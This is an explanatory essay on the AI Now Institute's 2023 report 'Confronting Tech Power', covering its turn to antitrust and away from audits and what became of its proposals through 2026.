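# AI Now's 2023 Report "Confronting Tech Power" and the Change of Strategy It Set Out

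## How AI Now came to write the report, and what it proposed

On 11 April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group known for its studies of bias and surveillance in artificial intelligence, published a long policy report, *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023). Kak and Myers West argued that the core problem with AI is the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry, especially in a few very large companies. They told other advocates which policies to push for and, less commonly for such a report, which ones to drop.

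### The institute and its annual reports

In 2016, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google led a symposium with the Obama White House on the social effects of AI. They opened the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017. The title page of *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) still listed Google and Microsoft beside the founders' names. The institute became independent in mid-2022 and says it takes no money from corporate donors. Amba Kak, a lawyer by training, and Sarah Myers West, who has a doctorate in communication, now run it, with Whittaker as chief adviser.

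People who study what can go wrong with AI fall roughly into two overlapping groups. AI ethics researchers mainly study harms to people now, such as a lending program that turns down creditworthy Black applicants. AI safety researchers mainly study severe harms from more capable systems, including existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AI Now comes from the ethics side. In 2018 it listed "safety and critical infrastructure" among its four research areas, but the safety failures that Whittaker and colleagues discussed that year were everyday ones. A self-driving Uber had killed a woman near Phoenix after the company disabled its automatic emergency braking, and an IBM program had recommended unsafe cancer treatments.

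The annual reports began before the institute was founded, and editions came out for 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019. Some of the early demands were blunt. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) called on core institutions to stop using "black box" algorithms, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, until there were methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness.

The 2018 edition followed a year of scandals, including Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in election campaigns. It opened with ten recommendations, none of which mentions antitrust law. Whittaker and colleagues wanted agencies that already oversee fields such as health and education to get wider powers over AI in those fields. They gave the Federal Aviation Administration as a model and doubted that a single national AI safety body would have the expertise. They asked for stringent regulation of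 facial recognition and of software said to read emotions from faces, and for communities to have a right to refuse facial recognition. They also wanted companies selling to government to waive trade secrecy, and all technology companies to protect whistleblowers and employees who organise. Four of the recommendations mention audits, which examine an AI system for faults such as bias, and all four favour more auditing for the public's benefit.

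A year later the emphasis had moved to resistance. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) described tenants who opposed facial recognition in housing, and students and Latinx activists who protested against technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies. Its twelve recommendations to policymakers, advocates and researchers dealt with uses of AI that widen inequality. Kak and Myers West were among its sixteen authors. In a talk excerpted in *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (AI Now Institute, 2019), Crawford and Whittaker identified five themes of that year, including a shift from "AI bias" to justice.

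The series then stopped in December 2020, when *AI in 2020* (2020), a short statement from the AI Now Institute, announced that there would be no annual report, "at least not right now". The staff doubted that the year would fit their usual "view from above". They also asked what their kind of research was for, particularly at an elite university, and whether one could study AI's social effects without studying the commercial forces behind it. There seems to be no edition for 2021 or 2022 either, and for most of that time several people who might have written one were working for the US government.

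### Why the authors changed course

Kak and Myers West thought that by 2023 researchers had largely done their job. Studies and press reports had documented discrimination in housing, credit, health care and education, and systems that did not work as their makers claimed. They wrote that the task was now to move "from identifying and diagnosing harms to taking action to remediate them". They were encouraged by the example of facial recognition. It had looked unstoppable when AI Now wrote its 2018 report, but cities across the United States had since banned at least some public uses of it after local campaigns.

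Their second reason was their time in government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Its chair from 2021 was Lina Khan, a legal scholar who wanted much tougher antitrust action against large technology companies. In November 2021 the FTC announced that Whittaker, Kak and Myers West were joining an informal AI strategy group as senior advisers. It also named the economist John Kwoka chief economist to the chair, to update how the agency reviews mergers. Kak and Myers West say little about their work there except that the experience "helped clarify the path for the work ahead".

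OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, during Kak and Myers West's last month at the agency. They regarded much of the excitement and fear that followed as hype, but they took the product itself seriously. They saw a danger of repeating the "move fast and break things" years, when companies tried out their products on the public and left the damage to be dealt with later. They also thought lawmakers didn't have to start from nothing, since companies that make AI already have to obey consumer protection, privacy and competition laws.

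Their last reason was what had happened to earlier reforms. Researchers had repeatedly shown that AI systems can discriminate. Companies accepted this but, in Kak and Myers West's view, then treated it as only a technical fault with a technical fix. Kak and Myers West expected industry to narrow other mild reforms in the same way.

Some of these reasons explain the report's conclusion better than others. A wish to act on well-documented harms, or alarm about ChatGPT, could just as well have led to a campaign for stricter anti-discrimination law. The experience of co-opted reform explains more, because if large companies can water down almost any rule about how their systems behave, it makes sense to go after the power that lets them do so. The report's use of merger review and competition law probably came from the year at the FTC. Both were absent from the 2018 recommendations but appear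 throughout the 2023 report, and its explanation of why large companies are so hard to regulate cites a 2014 article by Khan and the law professor Zephyr Teachout. The interest in political economy was older, since the FTC described both Whittaker and Myers West as scholars of the political economy of the technology industry when it hired them.

### The document and its target

The report has 103 numbered pages, divided into eight chapters and three shorter "spotlights". The chapters cover large AI models, the data advantage of big companies, algorithmic accountability, the use of software to manage workers, antitrust, biometric surveillance, trade agreements and the race with China. The spotlights cover limits on data collection, the industry's ties to finance and the harm it does to the climate. Most of the advice is for the United States, with some attention to the European Union, which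 was then negotiating its AI Act. Some of it is very specific. For example, a table of "windows for action" near the front includes a call for Congress to pass the whole package of antitrust bills left over from its 2021–22 term.

Kak and Myers West call their target "Big Tech" and admit that the term has no fixed membership. It usually means Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft, but they note that it sometimes includes companies like Uber or Twitter. The term became popular around 2013 and is a deliberate reference to Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil, industries whose consolidation provoked movements for public control.

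Kak and Myers West give three reasons for concentrating on these firms. First, many separate complaints, about surveillance, manipulation, inequality and economic power, either start with Big Tech or are clearest there. Second, other companies copy these firms. Google and Facebook built their businesses on advertising targeted by people's behaviour, and commercial surveillance then became the business model of much of the internet. Third, so many companies and governments rent computing or buy other services from the same few suppliers that a fault at one of them spreads widely. They cite a 2017 outage at Amazon's cloud service that took down several hospital and healthcare systems.

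Dependence is the most solid of these grounds, because one can check who rents servers from whom. The list's loose membership is more of a problem. Uber may be a good example of a company that manages its workers by algorithm, but it is hardly a single point of failure for hospitals. OpenAI, whose product set off the debate that the report joined, is not on the list. Kak and Myers West address this omission by treating AI start-ups as dependent on the big firms, which they argue have the advantage in data, computing power and political standing.

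### The four priorities

The executive summary sets out four strategic priorities. The first is to make companies show that they are not doing harm, so that the public and regulators do not have to find it afterwards. Kak and Myers West compare this to finance. The damage a large bank's actions will do is hard to predict but can be severe, and after several crises governments came to expect banks to demonstrate that they were managing the risk. Makers of food and medicine face similar duties. In competition law, companies planning certain mergers would have to prove that the deal would not harm competition, whereas normally the government has to prove that it would. Kak and Myers West consider even this burden of proof too lenient for some uses of AI, and want bright-line rules that forbid a practice in every case.

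Their second priority is to connect policy areas that advocates and officials usually handle separately. Their example is Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of changes to how advertisers can track people online. Google presented it as a privacy measure, but Kak and Myers West expected it to harm both privacy and competition, because it would weaken rival firms that depend on tracking across websites while Google went on collecting information directly from its own users. A regulator looking only at privacy might well have approved it. Links between policy areas can also help the public. AI is built from data, models and computing power, so a law that limits what data companies may collect and keep (data minimization) also limits which AI systems they can build. Eleven days before the report came out, Italy's privacy regulator had used data protection law to ban ChatGPT.

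The third is to notice when industry has weakened a reform, and to change course. Many advocates wanted Washington state to ban police use of facial recognition. The state instead passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that required audits and consultation with stakeholders. This let Microsoft say it favoured regulation while the police kept the technology. Kak and Myers West draw on this example to argue that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI. It fits their argument well, but it is a single law, and it doesn't show whether the advocates could have won the ban without the weaker bill.

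Last, they urge advocates to look beyond legislation, because legislatures stall. They consider worker organising one of the most effective ways to change what technology companies do. Their most striking example is a Catholic religious order, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, who used their rights as Microsoft shareholders to put forward proposals on the company's human rights record. The sisters sought a ban on sales of facial recognition to government bodies, and asked Microsoft to examine whether its lobbying matched its stated principles. Kak and Myers West do not say that the sisters won, and a shareholder proposal seldom binds a company even when it gets a majority. Such proposals are more useful for attracting publicity and making directors answer in public.

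### How sharp the break was

"Confronting Tech Power" is described on its cover as "our latest annual report", which places it in the old series despite the gap. The text also refers back to earlier editions, and the chapter on China begins from a warning in the 2019 report about talk of an "AI arms race". Kak and Myers West argue that this talk had since gone from an occasional debating point to a fixed position shared by parts of government, the military and industry, and that companies were using it to resist regulation. They describe their method as a "bird's eye view of the landscape", the sort of survey the institute had given up two and a half years earlier.

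Much of the 2023 strategy can also be traced to 2018, when Whittaker and colleagues described a "highly concentrated AI sector". They warned that corporate ethics codes could displace binding regulation, and that a certificate of fairness might let industry declare a problem solved. They also recommended funding for labour organising and lawsuits. AI Now's position on software that reads emotions hardened between the two reports, from calling for stringent regulation to holding that nobody should ever deploy it.

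The biggest change in AI Now's argument was the importance it gave to industry concentration. The 2018 report listed concentration as one of five causes of a lack of accountability, along with others such as the cultural distance between engineers and the people their systems affect. "Confronting Tech Power" treats it as the core problem and turns to competition law, merger review and trade agreements to address it. AI Now had repeatedly called for audits, but by 2023 it thought advocates were giving them too much of their energy. It also changed its position on what to regulate. The 2018 report called for rules for each use of AI, sector by sector, and explicitly not for the technology as such, while the 2023 report called for direct scrutiny of general-purpose AI, models like the one behind ChatGPT that can be adapted to many uses. This reversal was reasonable, since a rule for hospitals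 or schools does little to constrain a company that releases a model for no particular purpose.

The two documents also address different audiences. Four of the ten recommendations in 2018 asked technology companies to accept outside scrutiny, waive secrecy, protect dissenting staff and deal with discrimination in their own workplaces. All seven entries in the 2023 report's table of actions are jobs for legislators, regulators or campaigners.

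## The claim that AI depends on Big Tech, and the remedies proposed

Kak and Myers West made their main economic argument under the heading "There is no AI without Big Tech." They argued that building modern AI takes resources only a handful of companies own, so anyone who makes AI either is one of those companies or pays one. They described three advantages these companies hold.

The first advantage is data. A company that tracks what people search for, buy and read has an edge in making AI products for consumers, and it can get more data by buying other firms. The second is computing power. Large models need costly chips, data centres and engineers who know how to use them, and costs per user fall with size. Kak and Myers West cited estimates of $20 million in computing to train PaLM, a Google language model, and $3 million a month to run ChatGPT. Most start-ups rent their servers from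 large tech companies and, in Kak and Myers West's view, compete to be bought by them, which makes the start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The large companies can also put pressure on start-ups by restricting access to their services. In March 2023 Microsoft was threatening to cut off Bing search data from customers who developed possible rivals to GPT-4.

The third advantage is geopolitical. Industry and national security figures increasingly present AI companies as strategic assets in a contest with China, assets that "need to be boosted by policy, and never restrained". This standing gives governments a reason to let the companies keep their data and computers.

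### How a merger becomes a data advantage

In April 2007 Google agreed to pay $3.1 billion for DoubleClick, whose software helped websites sell advertising space. Google's own software for this had failed to catch on. The purchase gave it an exchange on which advertisers bid for space, and the leading ad server for publishers, which is the program that decides which advertisement fills each space on a page. Kak and Myers West concede that this was "not a conventional data merger", since Google mainly wanted the tools and their customers.

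Google gained the data advantage nine years after the deal. When the deal was under review, Google stressed that its privacy policies stopped it from combining its own user data with data from other websites. The privacy scholar Peter Swire told the FTC that a loss of privacy is a loss of quality, which merger law already counts as a harm to consumers. The FTC did not pursue the point and let the deal through in December 2007. By 2016 Google was powerful enough not to worry much that users would leave in protest, and it quietly dropped the restriction. It could then join its records on each person under a single identifier and sell advertisers much more precise targeting. It also hid the identifiers from publishers, which made it harder for them to track their own readers.

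Facebook's purchase of Onavo in 2013 is a more direct case. Onavo made a virtual private network, an app that routes a phone's internet traffic through its maker's servers, so Facebook could see which rival apps people used. That information played a large part in its decision to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion the next year.

Both stories show how a company can spend money to get better data, but not that such data makes better AI. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2018) that extra data brings diminishing returns, and gave the example of a program for recognising dog breeds that gained less and less from additional photographs. Varian was hardly neutral, but OpenAI's success supports his argument, since the company had no search engine or social network and trained its early models largely on text from the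 public web. The work of the legal scholar Elettra Bietti gives Kak and Myers West a partial answer. She thinks the advantage lies in controlling the infrastructure that produces and captures data. That is a better argument, but it makes data look less like an advantage separate from infrastructure.

### The remedies

European law has for years required data minimisation, including limits on what companies may use data for, but the results have been disappointing. Companies must show that their use of data is "necessary" and "proportionate", but nobody has settled whether maximising advertising revenue is a good enough reason, and regulators are overstretched. Kak and Myers West therefore favoured specific prohibitions, such as bans on advertising based on people's behaviour and on collecting biometric data at work. They wanted these rules to cover data that a company gathers on its own services,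 to avoid the problem they saw in Google's Privacy Sandbox.

"Confronting Tech Power" also called for merger reviews to count data as a source of market power and to stop harmful deals before they do damage. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had already done something like this when it made Meta sell Giphy, a library of animated images, partly because it worried that Meta could make TikTok, Twitter and Snapchat hand over more user data in return for access to Giphy.

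The most ambitious of the proposed remedies were the antitrust bills from the 2021–22 Congress. American courts have tended to judge a company's conduct by whether it raises prices, which is a poor test for services that are free to use. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have shifted the burden of proof to dominant platforms that wanted to buy a competitor. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped platforms from favouring their own products, as when Amazon ranks its own brands above those of other sellers. Other bills would have made it easier for users to move their data to a rival service, or barred platforms from owning businesses that created a conflict of interest.

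These remedies deal mostly with data, shops and advertising, and much less with computing power, where AI companies' dependence on Big Tech is easiest to demonstrate.

### What became of them

Two minor bills had already become law in December 2022. One raised the fees for filing large mergers, and the other let states keep their antitrust suits in the courts they chose. The rest lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, three months before Kak and Myers West described them as "currently before the US Congress". Senators reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act later that year, but it did not pass.

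Merger policy went better. In December 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department issued new merger guidelines, which recognise that a platform can weaken its rivals by buying data they need. The Trump administration's first FTC chair kept them in force.

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and some rights of consultation and control. The AI developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. These findings are about the best available evidence for the dependence that AI Now described. The staff listed risks to competition but proposed no remedy.

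European regulators could not use merger review, one of AI Now's main remedies, on the industry's most important deals, because the investors had bought influence and a customer without buying the company. By March 2025 the CMA had decided that neither Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI nor Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. The European Commission likewise concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. In November 2025 the Commission turned to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, and began investigating whether it should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

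The court cases had mixed results. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he ordered it to share some search data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search. In April 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, both of which it had entered by buying DoubleClick. She accepted that the purchase had helped Google gain this power, but did not think it proved illegal exclusion by itself.

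In its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute celebrated "major legal wins" against Google and Meta. The claim about Meta was premature, because that case was still at trial that spring. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not shown that the company still had a monopoly now that it competed with TikTok and YouTube.

AI Now can take little direct credit for any of this. The government had filed its suits against Google and Meta before "Confronting Tech Power" appeared, and the agencies announced their revision of the merger guidelines in January 2022. The best-documented channel of influence is the authors' own work at the FTC. They plausibly helped to interest the agency in AI companies' dependence on cloud providers, but their employment there doesn't show that they prompted the study of partnerships. Other cases look like simple agreement.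 *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, criticises governments for having no clear vision of what AI should achieve. IPPR wants them to enforce competition policy against the technology giants and build public-interest alternatives. This is close to AI Now's position, but other people had reached similar conclusions on their own.

### The "AI race" and industrial policy

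Industrial policy is government support for chosen industries, through funding, procurement, trade rules or protection. "Confronting Tech Power" has a chapter called "AI Policy as Industrial Policy", but the chapter offers hardly any industrial policy of its own and mostly criticises what others were saying and planning.

"Confronting Tech Power" first criticised the use of China as an argument against regulation. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry lobby group warned that antitrust bills would expose American data and intellectual property, and would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations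 linked to or funded by large technology companies. Companies also used China as an argument against privacy law, assuming that Chinese firms could do as they liked with personal data.

The officials' ties are a reason for suspicion, but they don't make the argument wrong. Kak and Myers West gave a better reply when they pointed out that China was then tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and expanding its data protection rules. But this reply is weaker than it seems, since some scholars think the Chinese government was mainly trying to bring its companies under control.

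The chapter also criticized the National AI Research Resource, a planned pool of data and computing for American researchers. A federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had warned that industry concentration threatened US competitiveness, and the resource was supposed to "democratize" AI. But the planners meant to rely on partnerships with companies, and Kak and Myers West argued that the government would probably end up renting computing from the firms whose dominance it wanted to reduce. They were partly right, since the pilot combined resources donated by AI companies with existing government supercomputers.

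### From criticism to a programme

In March 2024 AI Now returned to the subject with *AI Nationalism(s)*, a collection of essays on several countries. In her introduction, Kak complained that governments were paying for AI without explaining what the public would get. She questioned, for instance, whether they should buy educational software if the same money could provide more school lunches. She was also sceptical of attempts to create national champions. France, Germany and Italy had resisted strict European rules on large models, reportedly at the urging of companies such as the French start-up Mistral, and Microsoft then took a minority stake in Mistral.

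In *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, their chapter on the United States, Kak and West (2024) welcomed the Biden administration's promise not to equate the national interest with that of the country's largest companies, but found that its AI policy did not live up to that promise. They wrote that the research resource offered no "structural remedy" for the market in computing, though they did not offer one either. The AI Now Institute called the question of what kind of economy people want, and whether AI has a part in it, "the work ahead".

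The AI Now Institute seems to have published its first positive programme for industrial policy that October, for Europe. *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) made seven recommendations. Governments should first test the claim that AI will raise productivity. They should avoid giving public money to companies that already dominate the market, and attach conditions on labour, climate and accountability to any funding, land, water or energy they provide. Unions and affected communities would help write the conditions. The institute also warned against encouraging public services to adopt AI across the board, and called for enforcing regulation alongside investment.

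In the opening essay, *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy*, Kaltheuner, Saari and colleagues (2024) judged that Europe had failed to change the market in any meaningful way despite its many cases against Big Tech. This finding was uncomfortable for an institute that had put so much faith in competition law, and it helps explain the new interest in public spending. Even so, most of the seven recommendations are about how not to spend money. Proposals for what to build come from contributors such as the think tank Open Future, whose *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure* (2024) called for strategic public investment in digital infrastructure.

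### Are AI start-ups still barnacles?

Some start-ups fared as Kak and Myers West expected. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, once a promising competitor, and paid to license its technology. OpenAI and Anthropic did not follow this pattern. According to the AI Now Institute, by the spring of 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The two companies' models now rank with or above Google's.

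The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that the main players had hardly changed, since Microsoft backed OpenAI while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. But this reasoning makes the claim that AI depends on Big Tech very hard to disprove, because a start-up that fails or sells itself counts as dependent on Big Tech, and one that succeeds counts as another dominant firm.

The argument from computing power has held up much better. Fortune (2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, reported that planned capital spending for the year was about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The four companies together spent about $410 billion in 2025. Few other companies can build on that scale, and OpenAI and Anthropic still rent enormous amounts of computing power.

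AI developers can now rent computing from several large companies. When OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft in October 2025, Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon within days. The large companies have also come to depend on the developers they supply. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future business. Owning the computers is also financially risky. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, although the AI Now Institute had argued that Big Tech would profit from the data centre boom even if AI disappointed.

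Chinese models are harder to reconcile with the slogan. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best downloadable American model, made by Amazon, was about six months behind. So a company can make very good AI without owning an American cloud company. But Alibaba is a large shareholder in Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and anyone who downloads the model still needs powerful computers to run it. "There is no AI without Big Tech" is therefore wrong if "Big Tech" means the five American companies, but roughly right if it means very large companies in general.

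The most serious objection is that large companies are useful. Robert Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has argued that aggressive antitrust enforcement would weaken American firms in international competition. One could add that OpenAI and Anthropic became serious rivals to Google because large companies paid for their computing. The case of iRobot, the robot vacuum maker, also supports his argument. Kak and Myers West had listed Amazon's proposed purchase of iRobot as a data merger. Amazon abandoned the deal in 2024 after the European Commission objected, and in December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer.

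Drawing on the law professor Tim Wu, Kak and Myers West answered that governments should support basic technology and a wide range of companies rather than pick champions. Regulators could also object to particular terms, such as a requirement to spend an investment on the investor's own cloud, without banning the investment. The objection is a good argument against breaking up the companies that finance AI, but a much weaker one against regulating their contracts.

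### Are AI companies "never restrained"?

In 2026 the US government severely restrained one of its leading AI companies. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that might be open to sabotage or foreign influence. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's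 speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

"Never restrained" is therefore false as a description of US policy, and would be even without this dispute, since the government also delayed or withdrew some models in 2026. But Kak and Myers West used the phrase to describe how talk of a race with China presents AI companies, and they did not think the US government had fully accepted that view. They saw a promising sign in President Biden's 2021 order on competition, which rejected the idea that tolerating monopolies at home was the answer to foreign ones. The dispute with Anthropic fits their broader point that officials were coming to treat AI as a strategic asset. The Pentagon punished the company for limiting what the military could do with its product, which is different from regulating it to protect the public.

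### The turn to organising

By 2025 AI Now had lost much of its hope in Washington. *Artificial Power* set out five strategies for advocates: show how the AI industry works against ordinary people's interests, support worker organising, connect experts and campaigns that usually work apart, press for a "zero-trust" policy agenda, and offer a positive vision of innovation without AI at its centre. The term "zero-trust" comes from computer security, where no user or device is trusted by default. Regulation now came after organising, whereas in 2023 it had come first.

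The AI Now Institute gave a political reason. After the 2024 election, it saw growing agreement that focusing on working people's living standards was the way to build political power. The Trump administration had campaigned on that theme while courting technology and financial elites, and AI Now thought this contradiction was the administration's main weakness. It also admitted that the best-known debates about AI, over technical bias and existential risk, often seemed remote from most people's lives, and that AI expertise stayed mostly in elite, urban circles.

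The AI Now Institute proposed three issues to organise around. The first was the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, which used AI to look for savings and jobs to cut. The second was companies' use of personal data to set individual prices and wages. The third was data centres, which can raise electricity bills, use scarce water and pollute the air, and often receive large tax breaks while creating few permanent jobs. The institute could point to local campaigns that had led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. It also noted that the issue crossed party lines, with free-market groups joining progressives in attacking the tax breaks.

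Data centres were a good choice of target because they give people who may not follow antitrust legislation something to vote on, and because opposing them obstructs the spending on which the big companies' lead in computing depends. When technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

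## The argument that audits should not be the main remedy

By 2023 many lawmakers had settled on audits as their answer to harmful AI. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, required audits of the largest services. Several bills in Congress endorsed audits or similar measures, and New York City had passed a law requiring employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring software. In their chapter "Moving beyond audits", Kak and Myers West criticised audits and two related tools: impact assessments, in which a company records what its system might do to people, and laws that give researchers access to company data.

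"Confronting Tech Power" takes its classification of audits from Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who study and conduct audits. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own system. In a second-party audit, it hires a firm such as Deloitte to do so. Third-party auditors are journalists, academics and others who have no contract with the company. Not every objection to audits applies to all three kinds.

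### The case against audits

An auditor needs a standard. Accountants have one, but in 2023 AI auditors had no agreed methods or definition of harm. The Digital Services Act requires them to look for systemic risks to fundamental rights, a phrase that could mean almost anything, and Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods. Kak and Myers West feared that auditors would look only for the problems that threatened business least. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse.

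Even a good audit standard may cover too little. Most technical audits measure error rates in near-laboratory conditions. They do not show what happens when a busy official defers to the software, and they leave the company's business model unchanged. For example, an employer could disclose that it uses an algorithm to push wages down, and then continue to use it.

Audit rules also prescribe a procedure rather than a result, so a company can treat them as a cost of doing business. Microsoft, Google, IBM, Amazon and Meta had all publicised internal auditing efforts. In 2022 a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. Companies can also stop voluntary efforts, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

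Third-party audits avoid this conflict of interest, but they leave the work to people with little money and no power to demand data. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. Some reformers want affected communities to take part in audits, which would put even more work on people a system has already harmed.

The last step in the argument is that audits crowd out bans. Companies object less to audit requirements than to bans, so the requirements pass more easily, and legislators can then say they have acted. The main example is the facial recognition law that Washington state passed, with Microsoft's support, instead of a ban. The law requires suppliers to open their systems to independent testing. If a tester finds unfair differences in how well a system works for different groups, the supplier must draw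 up a plan to fix them, but the police can keep using the system.

Kak and Myers West viewed one Australian inspection more favourably. Australia's competition regulator suspected that Trivago, a hotel search site, was misleading people when it advertised the best prices. Experts examined the algorithm and found that it favoured booking sites that paid Trivago more per click. In about two thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest. A court ruled against Trivago in 2020 and later fined it A$44.7 million.

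The Australian inspection worked because the law already forbade misleading consumers, so the regulator knew what to look for and could punish what it found. This supports the conclusion that audits work best where the law has first defined an offence, which is narrower than "moving beyond audits". The Trivago case was also slow, since the fine came more than three years after the regulator sued. The Washington law did not prevent every ban. In 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, barred its own agencies from using facial recognition.

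### Concessions and replies

Kak and Myers West objected to making audits the main policy, but they still saw value in them. They called third-party audits "pivotal" to campaigns against harmful AI and wanted legal protection for researchers who collect data from websites without permission. They also saw promise in "governance audits", an idea from British regulators, in which companies document who makes decisions about an algorithm and how. They wrote that in an ideal world, transparency measures would exist alongside bans.

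One of the audits they praised is some evidence against the claim about crowding out. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces by gender. The worst error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, while no product exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Raji and Buolamwini, found that all three companies had released more accurate versions within seven months. Campaigners used such findings to help win the city bans that later encouraged AI Now. But the companies' response also supports AI Now's complaint about technical fixes, because a more accurate system can make police surveillance more effective.

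Few people have replied directly to the chapter, and Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini do not seem to have done so. But they set out their views on auditing in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), for which they surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten leaders. They too thought auditing lacked standards, but they wanted to fix it. They recommended compulsory independent audits to clearly defined standards, disclosure of key findings and possibly accreditation for auditors. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, likewise welcomed the spread of audits as a flexible form of regulation, although their title is a warning about audits that merely make a company look good.

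Later research gave some support to both sides. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, a group that includes Raji, interviewed 35 audit practitioners and examined 390 tools. They still considered audits critical, but found that the tools often fell short when practitioners wanted to hold a company to account. In *Null Compliance*, a study of New York City's hiring law, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so many of the others may not have broken it. Kak and Myers West had warned about weak audit laws of this sort, though Costanza-Chock and colleagues could fairly blame the law's drafting rather than audits themselves.

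The disagreement has not split the field. The AI Now Institute thanked Gebru and Abeba Birhane, another researcher on the audit tools study, for contributions and feedback on *Artificial Power*.

### Bans and the burden of proof

The alternative to audits begins with bright-line rules, and the clearest example is emotion recognition at work. Some call centres use software that analyses employees' voices for anger, and some delivery companies use cameras that supposedly detect aggression in drivers. Kak and Myers West objected that such products rest on bad science, which a competent audit could reveal. They also thought an employer has no right to infer workers' inner states for profit. That objection would apply even if the software worked perfectly, so no audit could resolve it.

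The EU agreed, and its AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Act relies heavily on assessments and documentation for other systems, which suggests that legislators can use both audits and bans.

For other products, AI Now wanted companies to bear the burden of proof, as banks and makers of food and medicine already do. It developed this idea in August 2023 with two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC, in *Zero Trust AI Governance*. The paper called for vigorous enforcement of existing law and for bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and fully automated hiring and firing. It would also have barred the dominant cloud companies from owning large commercial AI products. Before releasing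 a system, a company would have to document foreseeable harms and show that the system worked as advertised. After release, it would face annual assessments with independent third-party audits and full access to data. AI Now therefore kept audits in its programme as a check on companies that had already met the burden of proof.

*AI Governance at the Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, used this framework as its example of a civil-society proposal, alongside proposals from OpenAI and from California.

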